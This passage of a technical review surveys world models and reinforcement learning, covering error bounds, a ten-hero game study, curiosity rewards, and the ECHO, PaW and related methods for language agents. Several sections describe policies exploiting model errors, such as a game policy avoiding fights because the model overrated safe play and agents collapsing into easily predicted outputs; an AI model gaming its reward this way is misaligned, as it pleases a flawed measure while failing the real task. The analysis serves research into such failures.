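A reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, though, and the theorem doesn't show that training will find it. The paper therefore also works out when large reversals are impossible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most δ in total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. No two policies can then be reversed by more than ε in both returns as long as

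1/(1 − γ) ≤ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. With ε = 1, the limit is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model 100 times as accurate. δ is the largest error over all states and actions, which is very hard to measure for a model learned from images.

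### Wrong rewards and wrong states

A model can overrate a policy by predicting rewards that are too high or by predicting states that are too favourable. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the two effects. For deterministic environments, they prove that

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C ε_dyn

with

C = γ L_r (1 + L_π) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)) ]

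Here ε_rew is the largest error in any predicted reward and ε_dyn is the largest error in any predicted next state. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how quickly the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change with their inputs. For example, if L_f = 0.5, taking the same action in two states 1 apart leads to next states at most 0.5 apart.

With γ = 0.9, L_f = L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by 41.5. If both errors are 0.01, the predicted return can be wrong by at most 0.10 + 0.42 = 0.52. The dynamics error has the larger multiplier because each wrong state is the starting point for the next prediction. Raising L_f to 0.7 increases this multiplier, C, from 41.5 to 245.

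Since the bound uses the largest errors, it holds even for a policy that steers towards them. The difference in return between the truly best policy and the one that looks best in the model is therefore at most twice the bound, or about 1.03 in the example, if both policies respect the limit L_π.

The result requires γ L_f (1 + L_π) to be less than 1, which is restrictive. Even in an environment where objects stay where they are, L_f is 1. With γ = 0.99, L_π would then have to be below about 0.01, so the policy could hardly react to what it observes. In 525 simulated tests that met the conditions, the bound always held, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual gap.

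Timor and colleagues also distinguish random errors in the reward from systematic ones. Random errors with a mean of zero average out over many imagined trajectories, but systematic errors still bias the policy's gradient. A learned reward head makes mostly systematic errors, because it gives the same wrong reward each time it receives the same state.

### A ten-hero game with long imagined episodes

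*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) tested exploitation in a much larger game. Two teams of five heroes fight over a map with 206 units, and a game lasts up to 6,000 time steps. The world model predicts the full state of the game, with hand-coded rules for a few things such as when new units appear. A separate network, the policy, controls one team and trains only on imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, compared with 15 steps for Dreamer's imagined trajectories.

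The final policy won 421 of 600 real games (70.2%) against the game's built-in policy when it played the side called radiant. It never won when it played the other side, dire. When the built-in policy plays itself, radiant always wins. But an untrained policy won no games on either side, so playing radiant does not by itself explain the 70.2%.

The table shows how the win rate on the Radiant side rose over the project. The stages also differed in training length and random seed, so the differences in win rate between them are only rough estimates of what each change contributed.

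| Stage | Real games won as radiant |
|---|---|
| Short imagined episodes with the game's own reward | 0% |
| Longer episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More machines training in parallel | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for experience points, extra rewards for progress | 33.7% |
| World model retrained continuously on the policy's real games | 53.0% |
| No penalty for dying, policy kept close to a proven one | 70.2% |

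Before the last change, training collapsed repeatedly. In two runs, the policy reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. Cutting the learning rate to a sixth did not prevent the collapses.

Kieto looked for a warning sign inside the model and found none. During one collapse, the imagined reward, the imagined deaths and three other measures were only weakly correlated with real wins, with coefficients between −0.37 and 0.29. Real kills and deaths fell along with real wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to avoid fights, which scored well in the model's imagined games because the model gave too many experience points for playing safely and the reward penalised deaths.

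In tests from the same starting policy, removing the penalty for deaths delayed the collapse by about ten updates, while adding a KL loss that kept the policy close to the starting policy prevented the collapse. The final system uses such a loss with a weight of 0.3. It replaces the reference policy only when a new one wins at least nine more of 300 fresh radiant games than the current one. The KL loss limits how far the policy can move towards the model's errors, and the real games show which policy changes are safe.

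The study also measured the model's error in the games the policy played. The original model predicted the right number of destroyed towers on its own training data, but 1.79 times the real number in the final policy's games. After 200 ticks, its error in tower health was larger than if it had predicted no change. Retraining the model on the policy's recent games reduced the ratio of predicted to real destroyed towers from 1.79 to 1.16.

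To measure the effect of this repair, Kieto froze both models and trained policies in each, starting from the same policy, which won 53% of its games. After 40 updates, policies trained in the original model won 49.0% of their games and those trained in the repaired model won 58.2%, a difference of 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7). This is the clearest causal result in the study, since only the world model differed.

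The policy's style of play also matched the model's errors. The model predicted only 17% as many stuns as occurred, and a stun preceded just 7% of the policy's kills, compared with 26% of the opponent's. Heroes died less than half as often in the model as in reality, and the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every kill. Kieto treats this link as an inference, partly because policies from before the continuous retraining already played this way.

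The main training runs used one seed each. The final policy was chosen as the best of 13 on the same games used to report its win rate, although its win rate was almost the same on a second set of previously unused games. The project also needed about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between policies. It therefore shows that training on long imagined episodes can work when both the model and the policy are repeatedly corrected with real games, but not that it reduces the amount of real experience needed.

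### How large the gap is in other agents

Some agents show little sign of exploitation. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, built a planner that takes a few action sequences from a policy and adjusts each one by following the gradient of its predicted return, which is a direct way to find a model's errors. When they added the planner to Dreamer and tested it on swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted returns were close to actual returns across three seeds with ten episodes each.

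They suggest two reasons. The planner looks only 15 steps ahead, which leaves little time for errors to grow, and it carries out only the first action before planning again from a new observation. The test covers a single task, on which the agent averaged 147 out of 1,000, so it provides little evidence about predictions for high returns.

On the harder task of making a simulated dog run, the planning agent TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them at the end. Spieler and Behnke also trained several value networks in one agent and measured how much their estimates differed. Episodes in which the estimates differed more earned lower returns, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on how the agent chose its actions.

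Disagreement therefore seems to be a useful warning, and the main version of Dream-MPC subtracts a penalty for it from the predicted return. But adding the same penalty to TD-MPC2's own planner lowered its average score on all three benchmarks. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, the score fell from 761 to 166, mostly because of one reaching task. The penalty may also steer a planner away from good actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

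*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports a very large gap between imagined and real reward, but it is a March 2026 preprint by one independent author and has not been peer reviewed. It studies DreamerV3 in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal in a maze. After 500,000 steps, the imagined reward averaged 1.50, 50 times the average of 0.030 in the stored real data. The robot's return in tests stayed below 0.05. The gap nearly vanished when the reward also measured progress towards the goal, which fits the idea that rare rewards leave the reward head with few examples to correct it.

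Khassanov also claims that a fall in the KL divergence between the encoder and the predictor predicts exploitation about 50,000 steps ahead, with a correlation of −0.91. This is weak evidence, because the divergence fell and the gap rose steadily throughout training, and any two steady trends are strongly correlated.

One proposed remedy is to raise the weight on L_dyn when the divergence drops below 0.5 nats. In standard DreamerV3 this should have little effect, because free bits switch off the gradient of L_dyn whenever the divergence is below 1 nat. The preprint's claim that its three remedies together would shrink the gap by a factor of about 14 was calculated rather than measured.

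### When prediction error enters the reward

Some agents receive a bonus for prediction error, so that they explore when the task gives almost no reward. In a maze, this works as long as the error comes from places the agent hasn't visited. Once the model has learned a corridor, the bonus there disappears and the agent moves on.

The noisy-television problem arises when an agent is rewarded for prediction error and part of its environment is unpredictable. Suppose a screen on one wall of a maze shows random static, with each of its 1,000 pixels equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, so the total squared error stays at 250 per step however long the model trains. If reaching the goal is worth 10, the agent earns far more by watching the screen. One common remedy is to reward the decrease in error over time, which is zero for static because the model never improves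 at predicting it.

An agent rewarded for low prediction error rather than high can stand still in front of a blank wall. Language agents can similarly drift towards outputs that are easy to predict.

Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *WAM-RL*, use a reward of this second type to train robots. Their system has a video model that imagines the next few frames and an actor that turns the video model's internal features into motor commands. After the robot moves, the actor's reward is

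r_t = sim(x̂_{t+1:t+H}, x_{t+1:t+H})

where x̂ stands for the imagined frames, x for the real ones, and sim for a measure of their similarity. Nothing in this reward depends on whether the robot completes the task. If the video model imagines the robot failing to grasp a cup, the actor gets the highest reward for failing in exactly that way.

The method relies on the video model to imagine success, so Qian and colleagues continue training it, using only successful episodes. In Dreamer 4, applying the video loss only to successes would have made the world model too optimistic. Optimism is less of a problem here because the imagined video serves as a goal for the actor. The actor stops working when the video model's features change too quickly, so a KL loss keeps them close to their original values.

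The table compares success rates on LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks with household objects, and on a task of watering plants.

| Version | LIBERO-Object | Watering plants |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68% | 19% |
| An existing method that trains only the actor | 78% | 18% |
| WAM-RL | 82% | 22% |

WAM-RL's gains over the existing method are small and reported without error ranges. If each rate on the watering task came from 100 episodes, its standard error would be about 4 points. WAM-RL also differs from that method in its reward and in the extra training of the video model, so the table doesn't show which change helped.

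Qian and colleagues tried four measures of similarity on the watering task. The success rate was 21% when comparing pixels, 19% for motion, and 16% and 17% for features from two pretrained vision models. Motion separated successful from failed episodes most clearly, yet it did no better than the original model. They suspect that the pixel measure works best because the video model also trains on predicting images, and because the measure strongly penalises unusual actions. They did not test whether the actor came to prefer movements that are easy to predict, a shortcut that this kind of reward encourages.

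### Training the model to raise predicted return

A model trained only to raise the policy's predicted return can do so by predicting high rewards everywhere. Keeping an ordinary prediction loss in the objective limits this, but a large enough weight on predicted return can still outweigh the penalty for inaccurate predictions.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, found a shared objective that avoids this choice of weights. Their objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real expected return, and training adjusts both the model and the policy to raise it. For a decision with only one step and positive rewards, the bound is

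ln E_real[r] ≥ E_model[ ln r + ln(p/q) ]

where p is the real probability of an outcome and q the probability the model gives it. The version for longer tasks adds up similar terms over the whole trajectory. The term ln(p/q) is negative when the model makes an outcome more likely than it really is, so optimism has a cost.

Suppose a machine pays 10 or 1 with equal probability, so its true average is 5.5. The last column of the table converts the bound from a logarithm back into a return.

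| Model's probability of a payout of 10 | Return the model predicts | Return guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.91 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Training a model only to raise predicted return would lead to the last row of the table, or to a model that predicts an impossible payout of 1,000. The bound rules out the impossible payout, because its real probability is 0, which makes ln(p/q) minus infinity. The best model in the table is still optimistic, since it predicts the high payout 91% of the time instead of 50%. But the guaranteed return never exceeds the real return of 5.5, whatever the model predicts. Once it reaches the real return, only a better policy can raise it further.

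The same term also discourages the policy from exploiting the model. The policy trains on the bound too, so it loses reward for steering into transitions whose probability the model overestimates.

The real probability p is unknown in practice, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to tell real transitions from predicted ones and use its output to estimate ln(p/q). The guarantee then holds only as far as the classifier is accurate, and the policy could learn to exploit the classifier's errors instead of the model's. Their algorithm for larger tasks follows the bound only loosely. It performed about as well as earlier agents that learn a model, and better on some tasks where exploration is difficult.

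## Language agents trained on reward and on the environment's replies

A language agent can use one network both to act and to predict, because its commands and the environment's replies are text. Several groups have recently trained such agents on reward and on the replies together. How well this works depends on the weight and formula of the prediction loss and on which replies it covers.

### Acting in a terminal

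Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails its tests, using a terminal, which is a text window for typing commands to a computer. The language model receives the task as text and writes some reasoning and a command that runs the tests. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the command and adds the terminal's output, such as an error message about a missing file, to the text. The model then writes its next command with all of this text as input. In a web shop, the commands are searches and clicks, and the replies are the text of the pages.

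In *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, Microsoft Research, May 2026), each training rollout, or complete attempt at a task, could use up to 16 commands. At the end, automatic tests gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With the 8-billion-parameter model, often fewer than 15% of rollouts succeeded.

### How GRPO uses the reward

The researchers trained their agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value function. The model attempts the same task several times, and each rollout i gets an advantage that compares its reward with those of the group:

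A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If 2 of 16 rollouts succeed, μ is 0.125 and σ is 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Training makes the commands in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. Every token the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result.

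For each of these action tokens, the loss is

−min( ρ_t A_i, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

where ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20 or 30% before the model collects new rollouts.

GRPO does not train the model to predict the environment's replies, although they are part of its input and affect its later commands. If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the error messages and file listings in those rollouts.

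### ECHO's loss on the replies

ECHO adds a loss for predicting those replies:

L_ECHO = L_GRPO + λ L_env

L_env = −(1/|O|) Σ_{t ∈ O′} ln p(x_t | x_{<t})

O is the set of all reply tokens in a rollout, |O| is their number, and O′ is the subset the model trains on. p(x_t | x_{<t}) is the probability the model gives to the actual token x_t, given the tokens before it. This is the usual cross-entropy loss for language models. A token with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69.

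The extra loss needs no additional rollouts and little additional computation, because the network already produces these probabilities when it processes the whole rollout for GRPO.

Shrivastava and colleagues excluded from O′ the fixed warnings that the harness sends when a command has the wrong format. The model memorised these within about 60 training steps and could learn almost nothing more from them. The loss on real terminal output levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10 nats per token. It cannot reach zero because some of the output, such as file names and byte counts, is unpredictable.

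### The choice of λ

The researchers tried seven values of λ:

| λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.005 | Prediction gradient too small to have a reliable effect; the prediction loss could fluctuate or rise |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | Productive range |
| 0.1 | Performance levelled off or declined |
| 0.2 | Runs could collapse into rollouts whose outputs were easy to predict but no longer useful |

Runs could collapse at a weight only four times the top of the productive range. The paper describes these outcomes in words and gives no scores for individual weights, so it is unclear how much performance varies within the productive range or how many runs collapsed. According to the main text, all reported experiments used λ = 0.05, but the appendix lists 0.02 for the model already trained on demonstrations.

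As the model gets better at predicting replies, L_env falls and contributes less to the total loss, even with a constant λ. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore saw no need to lower λ during training.

### Why a large weight might change the commands

In the collapsed runs, the agent seems to have looked for predictable replies, although a prediction loss gives a policy no direct credit for them. The gradient shows why. Let π(a) be the probability of command a and ℓ(a) the loss for predicting the reply to it. The expected prediction loss is Σ_a π(a) ℓ(a), and its full gradient has two parts:

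Σ_a π(a) ∇ℓ(a) + Σ_a ℓ(a) ∇π(a)

The first part improves the prediction of each reply, and the second shifts probability towards commands whose replies are easy to predict. ECHO uses only the first part because it treats the replies in each rollout as fixed data.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to list an empty folder, which has a prediction loss of 0, or to run the tests, which has a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.5, and the agent could reduce it to 0 by always listing the empty folder. But no term in ECHO's gradient credits the agent for lowering the loss this way.

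The drift must therefore come about indirectly. The following explanation is an inference, since Shrivastava and colleagues did not test what caused the collapse.

Because both losses update nearly all the same parameters, an update that improves prediction can also change the agent's commands. When the two gradients conflict, a larger λ lets the prediction loss override what the agent has learned through GRPO.

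The problem could then get worse because the model trains on its own rollouts. If its commands become simpler, the next batch contains more simple replies and fewer successes. Once every rollout in a group fails, GRPO's gradient is zero, so the reward no longer moves the agent back towards useful commands. ECHO also averages the loss within each rollout, so each reply token in a rollout with 20 of them can have 250 times the weight of one in a rollout with 5,000. The runs generally had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point.

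To separate the two effects, one could repeat the run at λ = 0.2 with the prediction loss applied only to a fixed set of recorded rollouts. If the agent still collapsed, the changing replies could not be the main cause.

### Results on terminal tasks

Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps each, with and without the prediction loss. Two were the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an openly available language model. The third was the 8-billion-parameter version after training on about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger agent.

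They tested the models on 100 tasks held out from training and on TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 harder tasks. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. All figures are percentages.

| Starting model | Training | Held-out tasks | TerminalBench pass@1 | TerminalBench pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 54.9 | 2.70 | 6.74 |
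| Qwen3-8B | ECHO | 63.7 | 5.17 | 10.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | GRPO | 60.3 | 5.17 | 10.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | ECHO | 65.0 | 10.79 | 16.52 |
| 8B with demonstrations | GRPO | 63.5 | 7.64 | 14.38 |
| 8B with demonstrations | ECHO | 73.1 | 7.87 | 13.82 |

ECHO roughly doubled pass@1 on TerminalBench for the two models without demonstrations, but few attempts succeeded. Each model made 445 attempts, five per task. Successes rose from 12 to 23 for the 8B model and from 23 to 48 for the 14B model. The standard error of each rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 14B gain is fairly clear, but the 8B gain could partly be chance.

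When the model was trained on demonstrations, adding ECHO raised its successes on TerminalBench only from 34 to 35, and pass@3 fell. The same model improved by almost 10 points on the held-out tasks, so the prediction loss helped on tasks like those in training. The researchers suggest that TerminalBench also requires strategy, such as how to break up a task and when to stop, which models learn better from demonstrations than from the environment's replies. This could explain why ECHO recovered all of the benefit of demonstrations on the held-out tasks but only about half of it on TerminalBench.

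They also suggest that the TerminalBench gain is larger at 14B because prediction and control may compete more for capacity in a smaller network, but they did not test this.

To check whether the agents had learned how terminals behave, the researchers measured their prediction loss on 2,168 rollouts by a different model, Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-14B, ECHO reduced the loss per token from 0.24 to 0.07 on the held-out tasks, and from 0.30 to 0.23 on less familiar tasks. GRPO alone hardly changed the loss. The agents trained with ECHO could therefore predict replies to commands they hadn't chosen, though much of the improvement was specific to the kinds of tasks in training.

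### Training without a verifier

The tests that score a rollout often take a lot of work to write, so Shrivastava and colleagues tried continuing training without them. Starting from their best 8B ECHO model, they removed the GRPO loss and trained for up to 100 more steps on the prediction loss alone. The agent still acted in the terminal but received no reward.

| Tasks | Rollouts used | Change in success on these tasks |
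|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the training collection | All | +3.8 points |
| PyTerm: writing Python scripts | Only those with valid commands throughout | +10.0 points |
| Internal set of 71 unfamiliar tasks | Only those with valid commands throughout | +5.2 points |
| TBLite: varied terminal tasks | Only those with valid commands throughout | −3.9 points |

Training raised the agent's success rate on PyTerm but lowered it on TBLite, though the two rates were similar at the start. The researchers suspect that PyTerm's replies are more useful because an error message from a Python script often points to the line that needs fixing. TBLite tasks depend more on files, settings and running processes that the terminal doesn't display, so predicting its output may teach the agent little about what to do next.

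On unfamiliar tasks, the agent often made formatting errors or got stuck in loops, so without the filter it would have learned to predict the results of its own mistakes. The method therefore needs an agent that is already fairly competent. The table gives the best change at any point during training, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would at a stopping point chosen in advance.

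No loss applied to the action tokens in the experiment, yet some success rates rose and others fell. This is some evidence that the prediction loss can alter the agent's commands through the shared parameters. The experiment doesn't show that this effect caused the collapse at λ = 0.2.

### Random tokens in the replies

Some replies contain text that no agent could predict. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, search results list product identifiers such as B07DKGJR74. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that cross-entropy gives these tokens a disproportionate share of the gradient. Their method, PaW, also trains one model on its actions and on the replies, but uses a different prediction loss.

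Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and z the network's raw score for that token before conversion into a probability. Raising z changes p at the rate p(1 − p). The slopes of the two losses then have these sizes:

- For cross-entropy, −ln p, the slope is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p.
- For mean absolute error (MAE), 1 − p, the slope is p(1 − p).

For a random token with p = 0.01, the slope is 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.0099 under MAE, a hundred times smaller. PaW also clips the loss by ignoring every token whose probability is already above 0.2. This stops the model from memorising details of a reply that might be different next time.

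| Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy | MAE | Clipped MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |

Suppose a reply has 10 random tokens with p = 0.01 and 90 ordinary ones with p = 0.9. Under cross-entropy, the slopes add up to 9.9 for the random tokens and 9.0 for the ordinary ones, so the random tokens are a tenth of the text but account for more than half of the total slope. Their share is about 1% under MAE without clipping.

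The drawback of MAE is that it gives little gradient to all low-probability tokens, including important ones that the model has not yet learned. To see how often this happens, Lu and colleagues examined 1,000 of the least probable tokens in a sample of WebShop replies. They classed 81% as noise, mostly product identifiers, and only 0.2% as critical to the task. In an environment where rare words matter more, such as a terminal with unusual error messages, more of the tokens that get little gradient might be useful.

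PaW also applies the prediction loss only to the 75% of steps where the agent was least certain about its action. Actions the agent takes almost automatically usually have familiar results, so the environment's replies to them are less informative.

### A weight that falls as reward rises

PaW sets the weight of the prediction loss separately for each group of rollouts:

λ_g = max(0, 1 − R̄_g / R_max)

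R̄_g is the group's average return and R_max is the highest possible return. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, success earns 10. If 2 of 8 rollouts succeed and the others earn 0, the average is 2.5 and the weight is 0.75. The weight is 1 if none succeed and 0 if all do. The prediction loss is therefore strongest where reward provides the least information, and fades as the agent improves.

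These weights are much larger than ECHO's 0.05, but they apply to a different loss. The clipped MAE is at most 1 per token and its slope never exceeds 0.16, while cross-entropy has no upper limit and its slope can approach 1.

Lu and colleagues tested PaW on two sizes of Qwen2.5, with GRPO and with GiGPO, a variant that also compares individual steps within a group. The figures are success rates averaged over three runs.

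| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with PaW | WebShop | WebShop with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 70.0% | 77.9% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 87.6% | 90.4% | 66.2% | 75.3% |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 90.8% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

PaW did better in all eight comparisons, though some gains were no larger than the variation between runs. For the 7B model with GRPO on ALFWorld, the gain was 3 points, while the standard deviation was 5.2 points without PaW and 3.1 with it. On question answering with a search engine, PaW raised GRPO's average score by only 0.9 points for each of two model sizes.

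The largest gain came where training on reward alone had almost completely failed. Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, succeeded at 4.0% of WebShop tasks when trained with GRPO alone, because it rarely received a reward to learn from. With PaW, it succeeded at 62.2%. Predicting replies apparently changed its behaviour enough to produce some successes, which GRPO could then reinforce.

### Which parts of PaW matter

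The researchers changed one element at a time, using the 1.5B model and GRPO:

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Full PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Weight fixed at 1 | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| Cross-entropy in place of clipped MAE | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| Replies shuffled between actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens in place of replies | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Fixing the weight at 1 lowered performance by only about 2 points, which could be chance, since full PaW varied by almost 3 points between runs. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the adaptive weight. The last two rows show that the agent needs the real reply to each action, because training on arbitrary text adds gradients but helps the agent little.

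The agent did worse with cross-entropy than with GRPO alone. This seems to contradict ECHO, which improved on GRPO using cross-entropy. The difference may come from the loss weight. PaW's weight starts close to 1 when the agent rarely succeeds, about 20 times ECHO's 0.05, and training with ECHO could collapse even at 0.2. Lu and colleagues did not report testing cross-entropy at a weight as low as 0.05, so their result shows only that it fails at PaW's weights. WebShop's random identifiers may also make cross-entropy less suitable there than in a terminal.

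PaW made the model better at predicting replies. In a test of 256 unfamiliar ALFWorld situations, models had to pick the correct next observation from eight options. Accuracy was 28% for the original model, 22% after GRPO alone and 42% after GRPO with PaW. Reward-only training weakened the model's knowledge of its environment in this test, but made little difference in the ECHO experiments.

### Learning to predict before learning to act

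Training on the losses in sequence, instead of adding them together, avoids the need to choose λ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the model first to predict and then to act in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. They designed the method for environments without a reliable reward, such as a website that accepts a form without showing whether the entries are correct.

Their method, implicit world modelling, begins with demonstrations by an expert. At each step of a demonstration, the agent tries several other actions and records what happens. If the expert booked a flight, the agent might enter an invalid date and record the error message. Training then has two stages:

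1. The model learns to predict the next observation from the current one and the action, using both the expert's actions and its own.
2. The model learns to imitate the expert's actions, without the prediction loss.

The first stage can use up to about ten times as much data as the second, because each step of a demonstration provides several new examples. Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently beat imitation alone across eight environments, and that it gave reinforcement learning a better starting point where a reward was available.

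The losses can still conflict when training applies them one after the other. Learning to predict may damage the model's ability to act, and learning to act may erase what it learned about the environment. Dreamer 4 kept its video prediction loss while it learned to act to guard against this forgetting, but implicit world modelling drops the prediction loss at that stage.

### Is the next observation the right target?

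Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* that the next observation may be a poor prediction target, because it contains whatever the environment happens to display, which may not be what the agent needs to know. This is a version of objective mismatch, in which a more accurate model does not lead to better decisions.

One example comes from ALFWorld. An agent holding a cup stands in front of a closed microwave and has to heat the cup and put it in a cabinet. If it gives the command to heat the cup, the reply confirms only that it has done so. The reply leaves out two unusual rules of the game: the microwave can stay closed, and the cup remains in the agent's hand. An agent that knows these rules can skip several unnecessary steps.

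Their alternative, agent-authored world modelling, creates targets that describe such rules:

1. Before acting, the agent writes down three things it believes about the environment and three questions whose answers could affect its next action.
2. A search finds three recorded transitions relevant to each of these six statements.
3. A language model with 30 billion parameters uses these records to correct the beliefs and answer the questions in a short paragraph.
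4. The agent trains to write this paragraph when it is in the same situation.

The agent then learns to act. Cai and colleagues compared this approach with implicit world modelling and with no world-model stage, using the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5. The imitation stage used only 32 demonstrations.

| Environment | How the agent then learned to act | No world-model stage | Next observation | Agent-authored |
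|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Imitation only | 12.0% | 3.1% | 24.7% |
| ALFWorld | Imitation, then GRPO | 74.0% | 76.8% | 83.1% |
| ALFWorld | GRPO only | 71.6% | 13.2% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | Imitation only | 4.2% | 2.1% | 10.7% |
| WebShop | Imitation, then GRPO | 59.4% | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| WebShop | GRPO only | 58.6% | 54.2% | 63.8% |

On ALFWorld, next-observation training lowered the success rate from 71.6% to 13.2% when GRPO followed directly, but helped slightly when training on 32 demonstrations came in between. This may be because the model had learned to write the environment's replies where it should write commands. GRPO can't easily repair this because it needs some successful rollouts to learn from, whereas a few demonstrations can teach the model to write commands again.

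These results do not directly count against ECHO or PaW. Both methods use GRPO to train the model to act throughout training, so the model has less opportunity to forget how. Cai and colleagues did not compare their method with a joint loss or try their targets in one.

Agent-authored targets also have drawbacks. Much of their content comes from a larger model. A 7B agent that wrote its own targets still did better after imitation, succeeding at 52.3% of ALFWorld tasks compared with 49.6% for next-observation training, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. The targets can also be wrong. Three language models checked a sample against the recorded transitions and, by majority vote, judged only 80% factually correct. Human reviewers judged 70% of a smaller sample correct. Training on the environment's real replies avoids these errors, though the replies may leave out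 information the agent needs.

### How the two kinds of training combine

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, also found that next-observation training can damage an agent. They trained a 7B model on ALFWorld in two stages, first as a world model and then with GRPO for task success. The supervised version of the first stage used cross-entropy on the next observation. In the reinforcement learning version, the model wrote a prediction and earned a reward of 1 if a separate network scored its meaning as close enough to the real observation's.

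| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.7% |
| Supervised world-model stage only | 3.5% |
| World-model stage with reinforcement learning only | 32.7% |
| GRPO for task success only | 78.3% |
| Supervised world-model stage, then GRPO | 60.8% |
| World-model stage with reinforcement learning, then GRPO | 84.4% |

Scoring predictions by meaning gives no advantage to an agent that reproduces the exact wording, which may be why it caused less damage. But the results are sensitive to the similarity threshold that a prediction must meet to earn the reward. The final success rate was 84.4% with a threshold of 0.8. It fell to 71.9% with 0.5 and to 76.1% with 0.9, both lower than with no world-model stage.

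The researchers then examined how each stage had changed the network's weight matrices. A matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, and any change to it is a sum of components of the form

σ u vᵀ

where v is the input pattern that the component responds to, u is the direction in which it changes the output, and σ is its strength. Two components with the same v but perpendicular u's respond to the same information and use it differently. Their dot product is (u₁ · u₂)(v · v) = 0, so as changes to the matrix they don't oppose each other.

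Xu and colleagues found the 500 strongest input and output directions of the world-model stage in each matrix. They then removed parts of the change that GRPO had made afterwards and tested the agent again:

| Part of GRPO's change kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| All of it | 84.4% |
| Everything outside the world model's output directions | 88.3% |
| Only the part in the world model's output directions | 58.6% |
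| Everything outside the world model's input directions | 83.6% |
| Only the part in the world model's input directions | 81.6% |

Policy training did not need the world model's output directions, but it kept most of its benefit when only the world model's input directions remained. The two stages therefore seem to use much of the same information about the situation but change different outputs. When the researchers removed the same input directions from a policy trained without a world-model stage, its success rate fell from 78.3% to 66.0%. An agent trained in both stages appears to have learned additional ways to use its input.

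This suggests that prediction and control need not conflict just because they share parameters. But the analysis compares the total changes from separate stages, not the gradients of two losses at the same moment, so it doesn't show that the gradients in ECHO or PaW are compatible. It also concerns the world-model stage with reinforcement learning, whereas the supervised stage, whose loss is closer to ECHO's, did badly and changed the network differently.

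Xu and colleagues tested a loss like ECHO's during the GRPO stage, which followed a world-model stage that also used reinforcement learning. The model also learned to predict the replies in 32 transitions from its latest rollouts at each training step. The success rate rose from 87.0% to 90.4% on familiar kinds of tasks but fell from 81.8% to 79.5% on unfamiliar ones, so the average barely changed. An agent that has already learned to predict its environment may gain less from a joint loss than the untrained models in the ECHO and PaW experiments.

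## Robot models: keeping the control loss from damaging pretrained features

A language agent can act by writing text, but a robot needs precise motor commands many times a second. Researchers often add a new module to a pretrained network to produce these commands, and training this module can damage the features the network learned in pretraining.

### Vision-language-action models

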